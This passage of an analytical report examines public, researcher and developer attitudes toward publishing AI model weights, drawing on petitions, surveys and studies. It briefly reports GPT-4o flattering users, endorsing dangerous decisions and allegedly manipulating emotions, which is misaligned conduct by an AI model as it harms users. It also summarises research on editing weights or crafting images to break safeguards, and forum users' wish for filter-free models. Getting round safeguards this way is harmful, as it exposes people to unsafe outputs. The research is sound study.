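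Far fewer people signed these weights petitions than signed one to keep the service. By October 2026, 23,930 people had signed the petition to keep GPT-4o available and 472 had signed *Save GPT-4o*, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). ITHome did not count the other weights petition, which had 1,234 signatures the day after the model's retirement, according to its organiser's update (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*). Even if nobody signed both weights petitions, their totals come to about 7% of the signatures for keeping the service. The petition to keep the service opened almost a year earlier, which explains part of the difference.

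Posts on X had a similar balance. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model sorted them by demand into categories Wu had defined. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for keeping or restoring access to GPT-4o, and only 3.5% (976 posts) called for long-term preservation or independent use.

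That last category includes open weights, but also requests for OpenAI to keep old versions or let people run the model on their own machines, so the share asking for published weights was probably below 3.5%. Wu has not yet checked how accurately the AI model sorted the demands. The AI model could record only two demands per post besides access, so it may have missed some mentions of weights, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the overall picture.

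People who wanted preservation or independent use gave somewhat different reasons from those who wanted the service back. About 27% of posts asking for preservation or independent use appealed to public value or social ethics, compared with 12% of posts about access. Trust or a relationship with the model came up in 15% of them, compared with 25% of posts about access, and 26% appealed to users' rights. Demands for the weights were more often political arguments, and less often about personal loss, than demands for access.

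Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that a few users were building their own versions of GPT-4o shortly before OpenAI retired it. They could imitate only the model's style, because OpenAI alone had the weights.

The campaign's requests became more modest and more detailed after the retirement. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. It argued that OpenAI's 2024 safety assessment had rated GPT-4o low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. If OpenAI would not publish the model, the coalition wanted it to promise not to delete the weights. In October a campaigner proposed that OpenAI release only the finished model, without the training data or methods, and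 compared this to keeping a dish without asking for the recipe. According to ITHome, OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests.

The assessment that gave GPT-4o these low ratings put its persuasiveness, which worried OpenAI most, at the border of medium risk. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users and endorse even dangerous decisions. Families later sued the company, and some alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. OpenAI could withdraw the update, and the families had someone to sue, because one company ran the model. If OpenAI had published the weights, people could have kept running the flattering version, and it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for the results.

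The campaigners wanted a commons but proposed few rules for running one. In their press release, they asked for a model that would stay "uncensored" but did not suggest who would maintain it, decide on changes or deal with abuse. *Save GPT-4o* came closest to proposing rules, calling for a ban on commercial use and for "appropriate safety measures", which it did not describe. Most of the movement only wanted the company to keep selling them a service they had paid for and loved.

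### Models that belong to a public or a community

Some people have built AI models as shared resources from the start. Mozilla describes two such models, whose developers had very different ideas of sharing. One is Apertus, the fully published Swiss national model. A public consortium including the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained it on public supercomputers and released it in 2025.

Apertus is a public good, much like a public library. Taxpayers fund it, public institutions run it, and anyone in the world may use it without joining anything. Its developers excluded websites that had opted out of AI training. They respected site owners' wishes more than most developers do, but an opt-out is weaker than the explicit consent that Loakman and Lin's respondents wanted. Swiss citizens influence the project only indirectly, through the governments and universities that pay for it, and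 users have no formal role in making its rules.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, builds speech-recognition models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Large companies had little reason to build them because, as Mozilla notes, the language has almost no commercial market. Community members recorded the speech used to train the models. Te Hiku's licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

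Te Hiku restricts access to the recordings because a foreign company with more money and computing power could otherwise train its own model on them and sell the result back to Māori speakers. Under the licence, outsiders must ask permission, and the guardians can refuse a project that does not benefit Māori. These conditions break the Open Source Definition's rules against excluding people or fields of work, so the Open Source Initiative would not approve the licence.

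The arrangement seems similar to the fisheries Ostrom studied, because it has members who contributed something of value and rules about what outsiders may take. It also meets the public's demand for consent better than an unrestricted release could, although the community consents as a group and some members may disagree. However, independent researchers and developers cannot freely download the recordings and improve on the work, so they lack the freedom that open-source programmers value most.

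## What do AI researchers think should be shared?

AI researchers can publish their methods, code, data, results and any trained model separately, so a researcher who supports openness may have only some of these in mind. The most detailed evidence on what researchers feel obliged to share dates from 2019. Later surveys have reached many more people, but they include at most one question about release.

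### Methods and models in 2019

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed the American public in 2018. The following year, Zhang and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and received 524 responses, a rate of 17%. That year OpenAI had described its GPT-2 language model in a paper while holding back the full weights.

Zhang's team had each respondent rate three of seven parts of a research project. Of those who rated a high-level description of the methods, 84% said researchers must always share it. Of those who rated the trained model, 22% said the same. Most respondents (59%) also wanted a review for possible harm before publication.

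Each person rated three of the seven parts, so each sharing figure is based on about 225 answers (524 × 3 ÷ 7). The margin of error is 4.8 points for the methods (1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 225)) and 5.4 points for the model. For the question about review, it is 4.2 points if all 524 people answered. The 62-point gap between the methods and the model is too large for chance to explain, but it mostly compares the answers of different people, because only about 75 people would have rated both.

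A bigger source of doubt is that five in six of the invited researchers did not reply. For half of all those invited to believe that trained models must always be shared, 56% of those who did not reply would have to believe it, compared with 22% of those who replied, which is possible but unlikely.

The 22% counts only researchers who thought publishing models should be obligatory in every case, not everyone who favoured publishing them. A researcher who had published every model they trained but thought there should be exceptions would be among the other 78%.

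Sharing a method and sharing a model were already separate questions in 2019, because scientific custom required authors to explain what they had done, while the trained model was often a by-product. A researcher testing a new training technique might train dozens of models just to compare their scores, then delete them.

A description of a large model helps a laboratory that can afford to train one, while the weights help anyone with a suitable computer. This difference mattered little when models were small and cheap to train. Once training became expensive, a company could publish the idea and take the scientific credit while keeping the weights private, whether out of caution or to sell access to the model.

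If the 84% and 59% figures hold for the same population, at least 43% of researchers (84 + 59 − 100) believed both that researchers should always describe their methods and that someone should first check the work for harm. These views are compatible if a high-level description is rarely dangerous, or if reviewers can ask for changes but not block a paper. They conflict if reviewers can block publication, and the answers do not show which kind of review respondents had in mind.

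### What researchers publish in practice

Researchers' habits have roughly matched their answers. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) reviewed 146 papers about AI systems that work with computer code. Of these, 65 shared their code, 57 their data and 15 their model weights. Just over half shared nothing. Some of the papers probably trained no model, so the rate of sharing weights among those that did was probably higher than the overall 10%. The review suggests that older models were simple enough for readers to rebuild, and predicts that sharing weights will become more common because large language models are so costly to reproduce.

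Researchers already publish weights more often when the model is the main product of their research. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) looks at models trained on satellite imagery and intended for others to adapt to tasks such as mapping crops. Most of the papers it covers released weights, but 39% did not. In all, 19% of the papers released code but no model, so anyone who wanted to use that work would have to try to train the model again.

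The review lists missing weights first among the field's "troubling trends", since nobody can compare models they cannot run. It recommends that authors publish the weights under a named licence by the time the final version of the paper appears, or state what prevents them. This is a mild requirement, because a company with a commercial reason to withhold a model could comply in one sentence. But it reverses the assumption behind the 2019 answers by making withholding the choice that needs an explanation.

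### Safety experts and powerful models

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, ran in the spring of 2023. The centre invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.

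Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 statements, including one that AI companies should not release a powerful model as open source without first showing that doing so is "sufficiently safe". On this statement, 29 strongly agreed, 14 somewhat agreed, one neither agreed nor disagreed and seven disagreed, for a total of 84.3% in agreement and 13.7% in disagreement. Agreement was close to the survey average of 85.2%, but disagreement was three times the average of 4.6%, and only two statements drew more.

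The statement is weaker than it first appears. Companies could still publish models that they have shown to be safe, and the statement does not define "powerful" or "sufficiently safe". People could therefore agree with it whether they wanted nearly every model published after testing or thought no powerful model would ever pass. Schuett and colleagues labelled the statement "No open-sourcing", then changed the label to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in their results to avoid misconceptions. They suspect that abstract wording raised agreement across the survey.

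Answers to neighbouring statements suggest that the experts preferred gradual access over permanent secrecy. Of the experts, 92.2% supported releasing powerful models in stages, and 84.3% supported giving independent researchers access to released models through an API. Fewer (76.5%) agreed that companies should "strongly consider" offering powerful models only through an API, although this statement had the softest wording of the three.

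The survey gives no sign that AI company staff favour keeping models closed because it protects their business. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rating of the open-sourcing statement was 1.24 among company staff, 1.36 among academics and 1.27 among people from civil society. With 25 company staff and 11 people in each of the other groups, the survey could have detected only a very large difference.

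The bigger limitation is who received an invitation. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in the safety and governance of advanced AI, and acknowledge a likely bias towards experts they already knew. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind and none at Meta, which the survey included among the companies trying to build AGI. Two months after the survey closed, Meta published the weights of Llama 2. The 84.3% is good evidence of what AI safety specialists thought in 2023, but poor evidence for AI researchers in general.

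There is little newer evidence from experts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll on the website YouCongress in which AI experts split over banning future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". Some experts may have opposed a ban despite the extreme danger because it would be a law, whereas the 2023 statement described what a careful company should do voluntarily. Some may also have feared that a broad reading of "can be used" would cover any model with chemistry knowledge.

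AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of the field's longest-running survey, which began in 2016. The survey covers when AI will reach human-level abilities, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences may be, but not whether developers should publish model weights. No survey carried out in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers that question.

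### What 4,260 researchers worry about

The largest sample comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) started from 43,325 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories. They emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

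The survey's reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who began the questionnaire. The analysis covers 4,260 of them, or 4.3% of those emailed. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States and 8% in China, and the survey was available only in English. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The sample includes people who apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects, so it is much broader than Zhang's sample of conference authors.

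The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Concentration of power accounted for 3.9% and existential risk, the possibility of AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction, for 3.4%.

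O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to public debate, but the figure does not show that researchers consider extinction impossible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, could easily name fraud or unemployment as the bigger worry, because those seem nearly certain. Among people who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the problem of controlling AI, compared with 1% of those who did not.

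The answers also date from mid-2024, which is old for this subject. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that time it was easier to regard a rogue AI as science fiction.

More than twice as many researchers named malicious use as named concentrated power, but the written answers make it doubtful that this favours caution about release. One person in the malicious-use category worried about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". Keeping a model closed would do little about armed forces and corporations, which can pay for access or build their own models. Other respondents feared misinformation, which was already easy to produce with a chat app.

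It is just as uncertain whether researchers who worry about concentrated power would support publishing model weights. One respondent attributed this concentration to companies' control of "compute, data, labor, software frameworks". Publishing weights provides none of these, although it spares others the cost of the original training. Researchers who fear losing control of AI could also support or oppose publication, because published weights let more people study how to keep a model under control, but nobody can switch off the copies.

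A list of people's main worries also doesn't show how they balance several at once. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. People with both views might want a model published and still worry about it afterwards.

### "Advanced AI models should be open-source"

O'Donovan's team asked AI researchers whether they agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source, and most did. Malicious use was the most common worry in the same survey, so evidently many researchers did not think the risk of misuse was a decisive reason against open release. It is unknown how many both worried about malicious use and supported open-source models, because the team did not compare respondents' worries with their answers about open source.

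The team deliberately left "open source" undefined, so the researchers' answers are as ambiguous as the public's. "Advanced" could also mean the best model in the world or just a recent one.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 experts' view, because the two statements start from different defaults. O'Donovan's respondents endorsed unconditional openness, while Schuett's endorsed withholding models until a company had shown that release was safe. Someone could agree with both if they thought models should be open except for the most dangerous ones. The more important difference is who responded. Nearly half of Schuett's respondents worked for companies that train leading models, and most of the rest specialised in AI's risks. Three-quarters of O'Donovan's worked at universities, where many researchers depend on models that others have published.

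Academics' dependence on companies may explain some of their support for open source. A majority of O'Donovan's respondents thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. One said a main worry was that the "leading edge of research is not in universities". Open models give academics a way to keep taking part in that research. Their support is therefore partly self-interested, as is a company's wish to keep its weights, but that doesn't make either side wrong.

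Two-thirds of respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, which is in some tension with the support for open source. Free-software authors traditionally refuse that responsibility, and a developer who accepts it would be responsible for uses it cannot see once the weights are published. Researchers who hold both views need to explain where the developer's responsibility ends and the user's begins.

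Only about a quarter of researchers thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted some constraint. Among academics, 47% would require explicit permission from the original creator, as would 43% of industry researchers, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure for the British public was lower, at 37%, but a quarter of the public had no opinion, compared with 5% of researchers. Among those with an opinion, about half of the public and half of academics wanted explicit permission.

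Loakman and Lin's small survey found more opposition in both groups. The University College London survey also offered an opt-out system for creators, which probably drew people who would otherwise have been opposed. Both surveys found that most researchers reject unlimited use of other people's work. Taken strictly, that view would rule out many of the models they want opened, since developers trained most of them without asking permission.

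UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, also finds that researchers would rather hear from the public about how to use AI than about what to build. Publishing weights falls between the two, because the developer alone decides to release them but the public has to live with every later use.

### What researchers do with weights

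Researchers have practical reasons for wanting model weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open models in the title or abstract (*The Use of Open Models in Research*, 2025). They read about 550, prioritizing the most cited, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They compared these with 137 papers that used closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

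| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or subject with a small, specific dataset | 67% |
| Examination | Study the weights and the activity inside the model | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink a model so that it needs less memory or computing power | 27% |
| Modification | Alter a model in other ways to change its behaviour or efficiency | 16% |
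| Continued pretraining | Widen a model's general knowledge with a large body of text | 8% |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to one for images | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how a model runs on different machines | 1% |

Many papers did more than one of these things, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Researchers with closed models almost always typed in prompts and studied the answers instead. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model. By CSET's count, five of the eight ways of using a model are impossible without the weights, two mostly require them, and only prompting can be done without them.

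A service that lets customers fine-tune a closed model is a poor substitute for an open model. Companies that offer this reveal little or nothing about how the process works, so a scientist cannot say what caused an improvement. Researchers at Ohio State University built a collection of chemistry problems and fine-tuned several open models on it, which let them compare the models. One of the fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus at many chemistry tasks.

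New techniques spread the same way. In 2021 researchers at Stanford used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task without updating most of its weights. Other researchers have cited their paper more than 4,000 times. GPT-2 accounts for 49 of the 258 entries in the CSET sample, although later models had long overtaken it.

Examining a model's weights is the use that bears most directly on safety. One team changed single layers of a model and found that even small edits could make it give harmful answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Another designed images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time, including by breaking its safeguards. The weights let an attacker calculate how each small change to an image will affect the answer, while someone who can only send prompts has to guess.

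Tse and colleagues also argue that publishing weights helps science by letting outsiders check a developer's claims against the model's behavior and repeat published experiments. If the owner of a closed model withdraws it, nobody can repeat the studies that used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that open weights let researchers study leading models they could never afford to train, which matters most in poorer countries. Tse and colleagues concede that nobody can reproduce the original training from the weights alone. None of the eight model families in the CSET study came with its training data, so researchers could examine the models but could not fully trace why they turned out as they did.

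Miller and colleagues selected the 258 papers because they depended on weights, so the papers can't be used to estimate how much of AI research does. Of the 516 different papers they read that mentioned an open model prominently, 242 needed the weights, and this 47% is a fairer figure. Many of the others only referred to the model in passing. The study also covers only published work, which favours universities. Academic authors contributed to nearly 90% of the papers and company authors to about half, so the demand for weights isn't confined to people without a laboratory of their own.

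Most of the models in the sample have between 7 billion and 70 billion weights, small enough to run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Their popularity is strong evidence that research benefits from good small models, but weaker evidence that it needs the weights of the most powerful ones, which few universities could run. The exception is research on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, such as deceiving the people who test them, because results from a small model may be misleading.

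For that work, companies could give researchers much deeper access to closed models, including a view of their internal activity, without letting anyone download the weights. Miller and colleagues think companies limit access because they fear exposing their intellectual property and losing revenue. The 2023 experts overwhelmingly endorsed API access for independent researchers, but companies' current APIs allow little beyond prompting.

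## Why do software developers choose open models?

Software developers want a model that works in their product at a price they can afford, and they seldom need to study its weights as researchers do. Most of them can choose between open and closed models. Some believe on principle that companies should publish models, while others would use any model that is cheap and good enough. Survey counts of open-model users include both groups.

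### Use and deployment in 2026

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

More developers in the sample had used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but fewer had an open model in production, meaning in a live service. Of the developers who used open models, 51% had one in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. That is about 40% of the whole sample for open models (0.79 × 0.51) and 45% for closed ones (0.71 × 0.63). Much of the open-model use must therefore be testing or early development.

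SlashData attributes open models' lower rate of reaching production to the work of running a model yourself. Its main evidence is a comparison of 954 professional developers by company size. Closed models reached production for 54% of their users at small businesses and 73% at the largest firms, while the share for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. If money or expertise were the problem, large companies should have been able to solve it. In Mozilla's breakdown of 1,411 answers about obstacles to using open models, only 17% cited inadequate performance, compared with 27% for computing costs and 26% for security, privacy or compliance.

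@IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese trade-press account of the report's first edition, lists the complaints that most separated developers who gave up on open models from those who stayed. Poor performance showed the largest difference (12 points), followed by trouble fitting the model into existing systems (11 points) and maintenance (10 points). Mozilla treats all three as operational problems, which seems generous in the case of performance. Complaints about quality are rare overall partly because most users of open models are satisfied with them.

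Large firms may also prefer closed models for reasons that better tools would not remove. Mozilla acknowledges that closed models come with security certifications and a supplier that a customer can hold to a contract. A bank's lawyers may value those more than easier installation.

Mozilla urged readers to "Be owners, not renters" when it announced the report. It published the production figures even though they do not help its campaign for openness, which makes the rest of the survey easier to trust.

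### Cost, privacy and the fear of being cut off

Cost and privacy were the developers' top reasons for choosing models, according to Mozilla. SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero added that buyers were prioritising licence terms (31%) and ownership (26%), which he interpreted as a move toward control and flexibility. Those two answers come closest to the concerns of the free software movement, but a company may care about a licence only to make sure it can sell its product, and about ownership only to avoid a price rise.

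The Open Source Initiative also names control and the ability to audit a model as reasons for adoption, but it attributes a significant share of the growth to cost and performance. It advocates for open source, so it had reason to credit principle instead. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese models, lists openness among product builders' top criteria, along with how well a model performs on their tasks.

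Open models can save companies a lot of money. The payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73% by serving open ones itself, according to @IT's account of Mozilla's report. The report also mentions a Microsoft division that cancelled most of its licences for Anthropic's Claude Code after the charges used up a year's AI budget in a few months, and Uber, which spent its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. Both companies were cutting back on paid tools, but that doesn't mean they switched to open models.

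Developers who choose open models for their price may leave if it rises. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open model. Published weights give customers some protection, because another company can host the same models and charge less.

A month after the survey, developers who want to own their systems got a new argument for open models. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and companies that had built on the model lost it without notice. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, uses the episode to argue that nobody else can switch off a model that runs on your own machine.

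It is hard to say whether a developer who moves to an open model after such a scare is acting on conviction or convenience. The motive is practical, since the product has to stay online, but it is also close to Richard Stallman's complaint that people who depend on a program they cannot change are under its developer's control. Many developers probably come to believe something similar after a supplier has let them down.

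### What developers say they believe

Two surveys from early 2025 asked more directly about attitudes. Like the 2026 survey, both relied on developers who were willing to answer, because nobody keeps a list of the world's developers to sample from at random.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlashData and Mozilla, May 2026 | 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications | Models they use | 79% use open models, 71% closed ones |
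| Stack Overflow, March 2025 | Over 1,000 users of a programming question-and-answer site | Trust in "open-source AI" | 86% say it serves the public's best interest |
| McKinsey, with the Mozilla Foundation and another foundation, early 2025 | Over 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries | Their organisation's use of "open source AI" | 63% work where an open model is in use |

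Stack Overflow's *Open-source AI* found more trust in open-source AI than in proprietary AI. For personal or school projects, 66% trusted open-source AI and 52% trusted proprietary AI. For development work, the figures were 61% and 47%.

Respondents were already friendly to openness, since 82% had some or a great deal of experience with open-source technology. "Open-source AI" could mean programming libraries as well as models, so some of the trust they reported may be in open libraries, which programmers have relied on for decades.

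Respondents trusted open-source AI but split almost evenly on whether it was a security risk, with 44% saying it was and 48% saying it was not. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% (86 + 44 − 100) thought open-source AI both served the public and was a security risk. Respondents may have been thinking more of flaws that expose the user, such as malicious code hidden in a download, than of criminals using a powerful model.

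Stack Overflow overstates the 86% figure when it presents it as a strong belief that AI should be open source as a matter of ethics. A person can think open-source AI is good for the public without thinking every company has a duty to publish its models. It is also easy to agree with a flattering statement when the question mentions no drawbacks.

The respondents to McKinsey's survey managed budgets, and their answers were more about business. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* reports that 60% of decision makers found open-source AI cheaper to implement than similar proprietary tools. The leading barriers were security and compliance (56%) and uncertainty about long-term support (45%). Among leaders who preferred proprietary tools, 72% gave "security, risk, and control over system" as a top reason. People choose both open and proprietary models for control, which can mean either running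 the model themselves or having a supplier who must fix it.

McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* found that over 70% of respondents were open to using either open-source or proprietary technology. But 81% of developers said experience with open-source AI tools was highly valued in their field, and 66% said working with them mattered to their job satisfaction. Career prospects and job satisfaction can therefore give developers reasons to recommend open tools apart from cost or ethics.

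The difference between the 63% in McKinsey's survey and the 79% in SlashData's is not evidence of growth between 2025 and 2026. McKinsey's respondents reported on whole organisations, while SlashData surveyed individuals who were already building with AI and were therefore more likely to have tried an open model.

### China and East Asia

Adoption was highest in Greater China and in the rest of East Asia, at 89% each. These regions had roughly 200 and 160 respondents, so either figure could be off by 4 or 5 points by chance, which is less than the 10-point gap from the global 79%. Developers used closed models more than open ones only in South America and Western Europe.

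Mozilla links the East Asian figures to national strategy, but developers there have more immediate reasons to use open models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and several of the best open models come from Chinese companies and work well in Chinese. Chinese developers also seemed less worried about risks to their own systems. Security, privacy or compliance was an obstacle for 18% of respondents in Greater China, compared with 27% in North America and 39% in South Asia. This may be because a Chinese firm using a Chinese model doesn't have to justify a foreign supplier to its lawyers.

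No survey appears to have asked Chinese developers in detail why they value openness. The best accounts come from people who work with them or employ them. Tiezhen Wang, who until recently helped researchers in China and the wider region publish models on Hugging Face, explained their motives in a podcast interview, AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*. He thinks researchers favour openness by default because they come from universities, where others must be able to check a result. Publication also puts their names on their work, so Merton's account of scientific credit applies to their job prospects too. An engineer who spends five years on a secret project has little to show a university afterwards, while everyone can see who contributed to DeepSeek's models.

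Wang says executives took longer to persuade. Before DeepSeek's success, many companies would publish a mediocre model and keep a good one for themselves. Then they noticed that a high score on a public benchmark promoted them better than paid advertising. Moonshot had been spending tens of millions of yuan a year promoting its chatbot Kimi to attract users who soon left. Openness also helped with hiring, and some firms released lesser models mainly to keep their researchers happy.

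The commercial case for open models has limits, because other companies can host a published model and earn money from it while its maker gets nothing. Wang, AI Proem's guest, says that Kimi's developer and another Chinese company, MiniMax, have responded with more restrictive licences. He expects a standard compromise within a year or two. Wang's old job was to promote open models, so he may overstate how widely they appeal, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the free-riding.

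DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems more motivated by conviction. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that engineers get a sense of accomplishment when others build on their work, that sharing earns the company respect, and that secrecy would give only a temporary advantage. He also promised not to switch to closed models. Liang could take this position because his hedge fund was paying for the research.

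The commercial side was more visible two years later. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyses leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting in which Liang told investors that business customers were the largest source of revenue. Since anyone may run DeepSeek's models for free, those customers must be paying the company to run the models for them. The dangers of AGI never came up. This is weak evidence of what Liang thinks, because a meeting with investors is an unlikely place to discuss them, but it fits a culture in which people have argued for openness on the grounds of credit, talent and progress.

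### "Freedom 0" in a deepfake project

Contributors' views of their responsibility for misuse are difficult to learn from a questionnaire. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people involved in a free program for making deepfakes, which are videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. This is an extreme case, since a 2019 study found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. The project's leaders opposed that use publicly and banned people who asked for help with it.

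The program's leaders did not think they could do much more. Its licence guarantees "Freedom 0", the freedom to run software for any purpose, and one leader treated this as settled, saying "There are no restrictions on it." Another contributor said of the licence, "There is no takesies-backsies." That was nearly true, because changing the terms would have required the agreement of many anonymous past contributors. But the current leaders talked as if they had had no say in the licence, when they had chosen it themselves.

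Two other beliefs made the leaders feel less responsible. One was that the technology was inevitable. Contributors thought shutting down the project would achieve nothing because people would use a rival program. The other was that a tool is neutral. One contributor said that blaming the project for a cruel video was "like blaming the people that make the paint and the canvas".

These beliefs shaped what the project built. Its leaders discussed a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to mark videos as fake, but rejected both. They reasoned that anyone could delete the filter from the code and that users might move to an altered copy whose community had no rules. One participant countered that most people who want to make such videos are not good programmers, so a filter would stop many of them, though not everyone.

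They relied instead on refusing support. Widder and colleagues think this had a real effect, because beginners need a lot of help and the community took the rule seriously. But one leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, and he still used the reports to fix bugs because he could not stop those people and wanted better software. Reputation also mattered, since Google had removed the project from its search results and GitHub had put it behind a login page.

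Interviews with eleven men, mostly from the United States and Europe, cannot show how common these beliefs are. The researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so contributors to similar programs may well worry about it less. The interviews are more useful for showing how the beliefs work together. A developer who accepts Freedom 0, inevitability and neutrality can sincerely dislike a harmful use and still feel no duty to prevent it. Most AI researchers in the University College London survey took the opposite view of a creator's responsibility.

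### Running models at home

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers. They collected the forum's posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

Members disagree about what openness means, and their disagreement resembles the dispute over the Open Source AI Definition. Some purists insist that the training data and code be open. Others point out that open-source licences have never required a program's icons to be open, and argue that weights are like icons because users can supply their own. On this view, a program can be open source whatever model it runs.

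The pragmatists care about what they can do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", since almost nobody can afford to retrain the model, and valued the weights far more. They tolerated Meta's motives and its licence, whose commercial limits would never affect them. "It's not like Meta owes it to anyone", one wrote. Many members understood that companies give models away to sell something else, and thought this was fair as long as the companies kept releasing models.

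Their reasons for running models at home overlap with those in the developer surveys. One member complained that unannounced changes to an API had broken working software, and another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words private. Members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's service. Both may be right, because the savings depend on the model and how heavily the machine is used.

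Some forum members also wanted models without safety filters, for horror stories or erotic role-play, a motive that company surveys are unlikely to pick up. One compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". These users see a benefit in the removal of safeguards, which critics consider the main danger of open release. Lee and colleagues found that members had little fear of misuse. Members expected bad actors to exist whatever the law said, and thought that banning models from trusted sites would push people toward unsafe copies. Some welcomed publication because it would make AI harder to regulate.

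People who join a forum for running models at home have already chosen open models, and Lee's team favoured the threads with the most comments, which probably contain more arguments than typical posts. The newest posts date from January 2025. Still, unlike surveys, the forum provides evidence of people giving up time and money. When the creator of a model called WizardVicunaLM could not afford to train larger versions, other members donated the computing power and shared the results with everyone.

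### Does using open models mean supporting their release?

Open-source values explain developers' choice of open models only to a limited extent. Someone who believed, like the GNU Project, that distributing a closed model wrongs its users would presumably avoid closed models where possible. In the SlashData survey, 71% of developers used closed models, so at most 29% might have been avoiding them on principle, and many of those probably just found an open model that was cheaper. Usage can also understate support for openness, because an employee who favours it may have to work with whatever the company has bought. Stack Overflow noted that the models its users preferred were not always the ones they used most.

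Many users of open models never handle the weights. DeepSeek's paying customers send requests to its servers much as OpenAI's customers do. They benefit indirectly from the published weights, since they can later change hosts or run the model themselves, but some may not know or care that the weights are public.

Sacrifices such as donating computing power or maintaining a tool without pay are better evidence of conviction. Enough people make such sacrifices to keep the open ecosystem working, but they are a small part of the 79%. The 86% in Stack Overflow's survey suggests that a much larger group sympathizes with them, as long as doing so requires no sacrifice.

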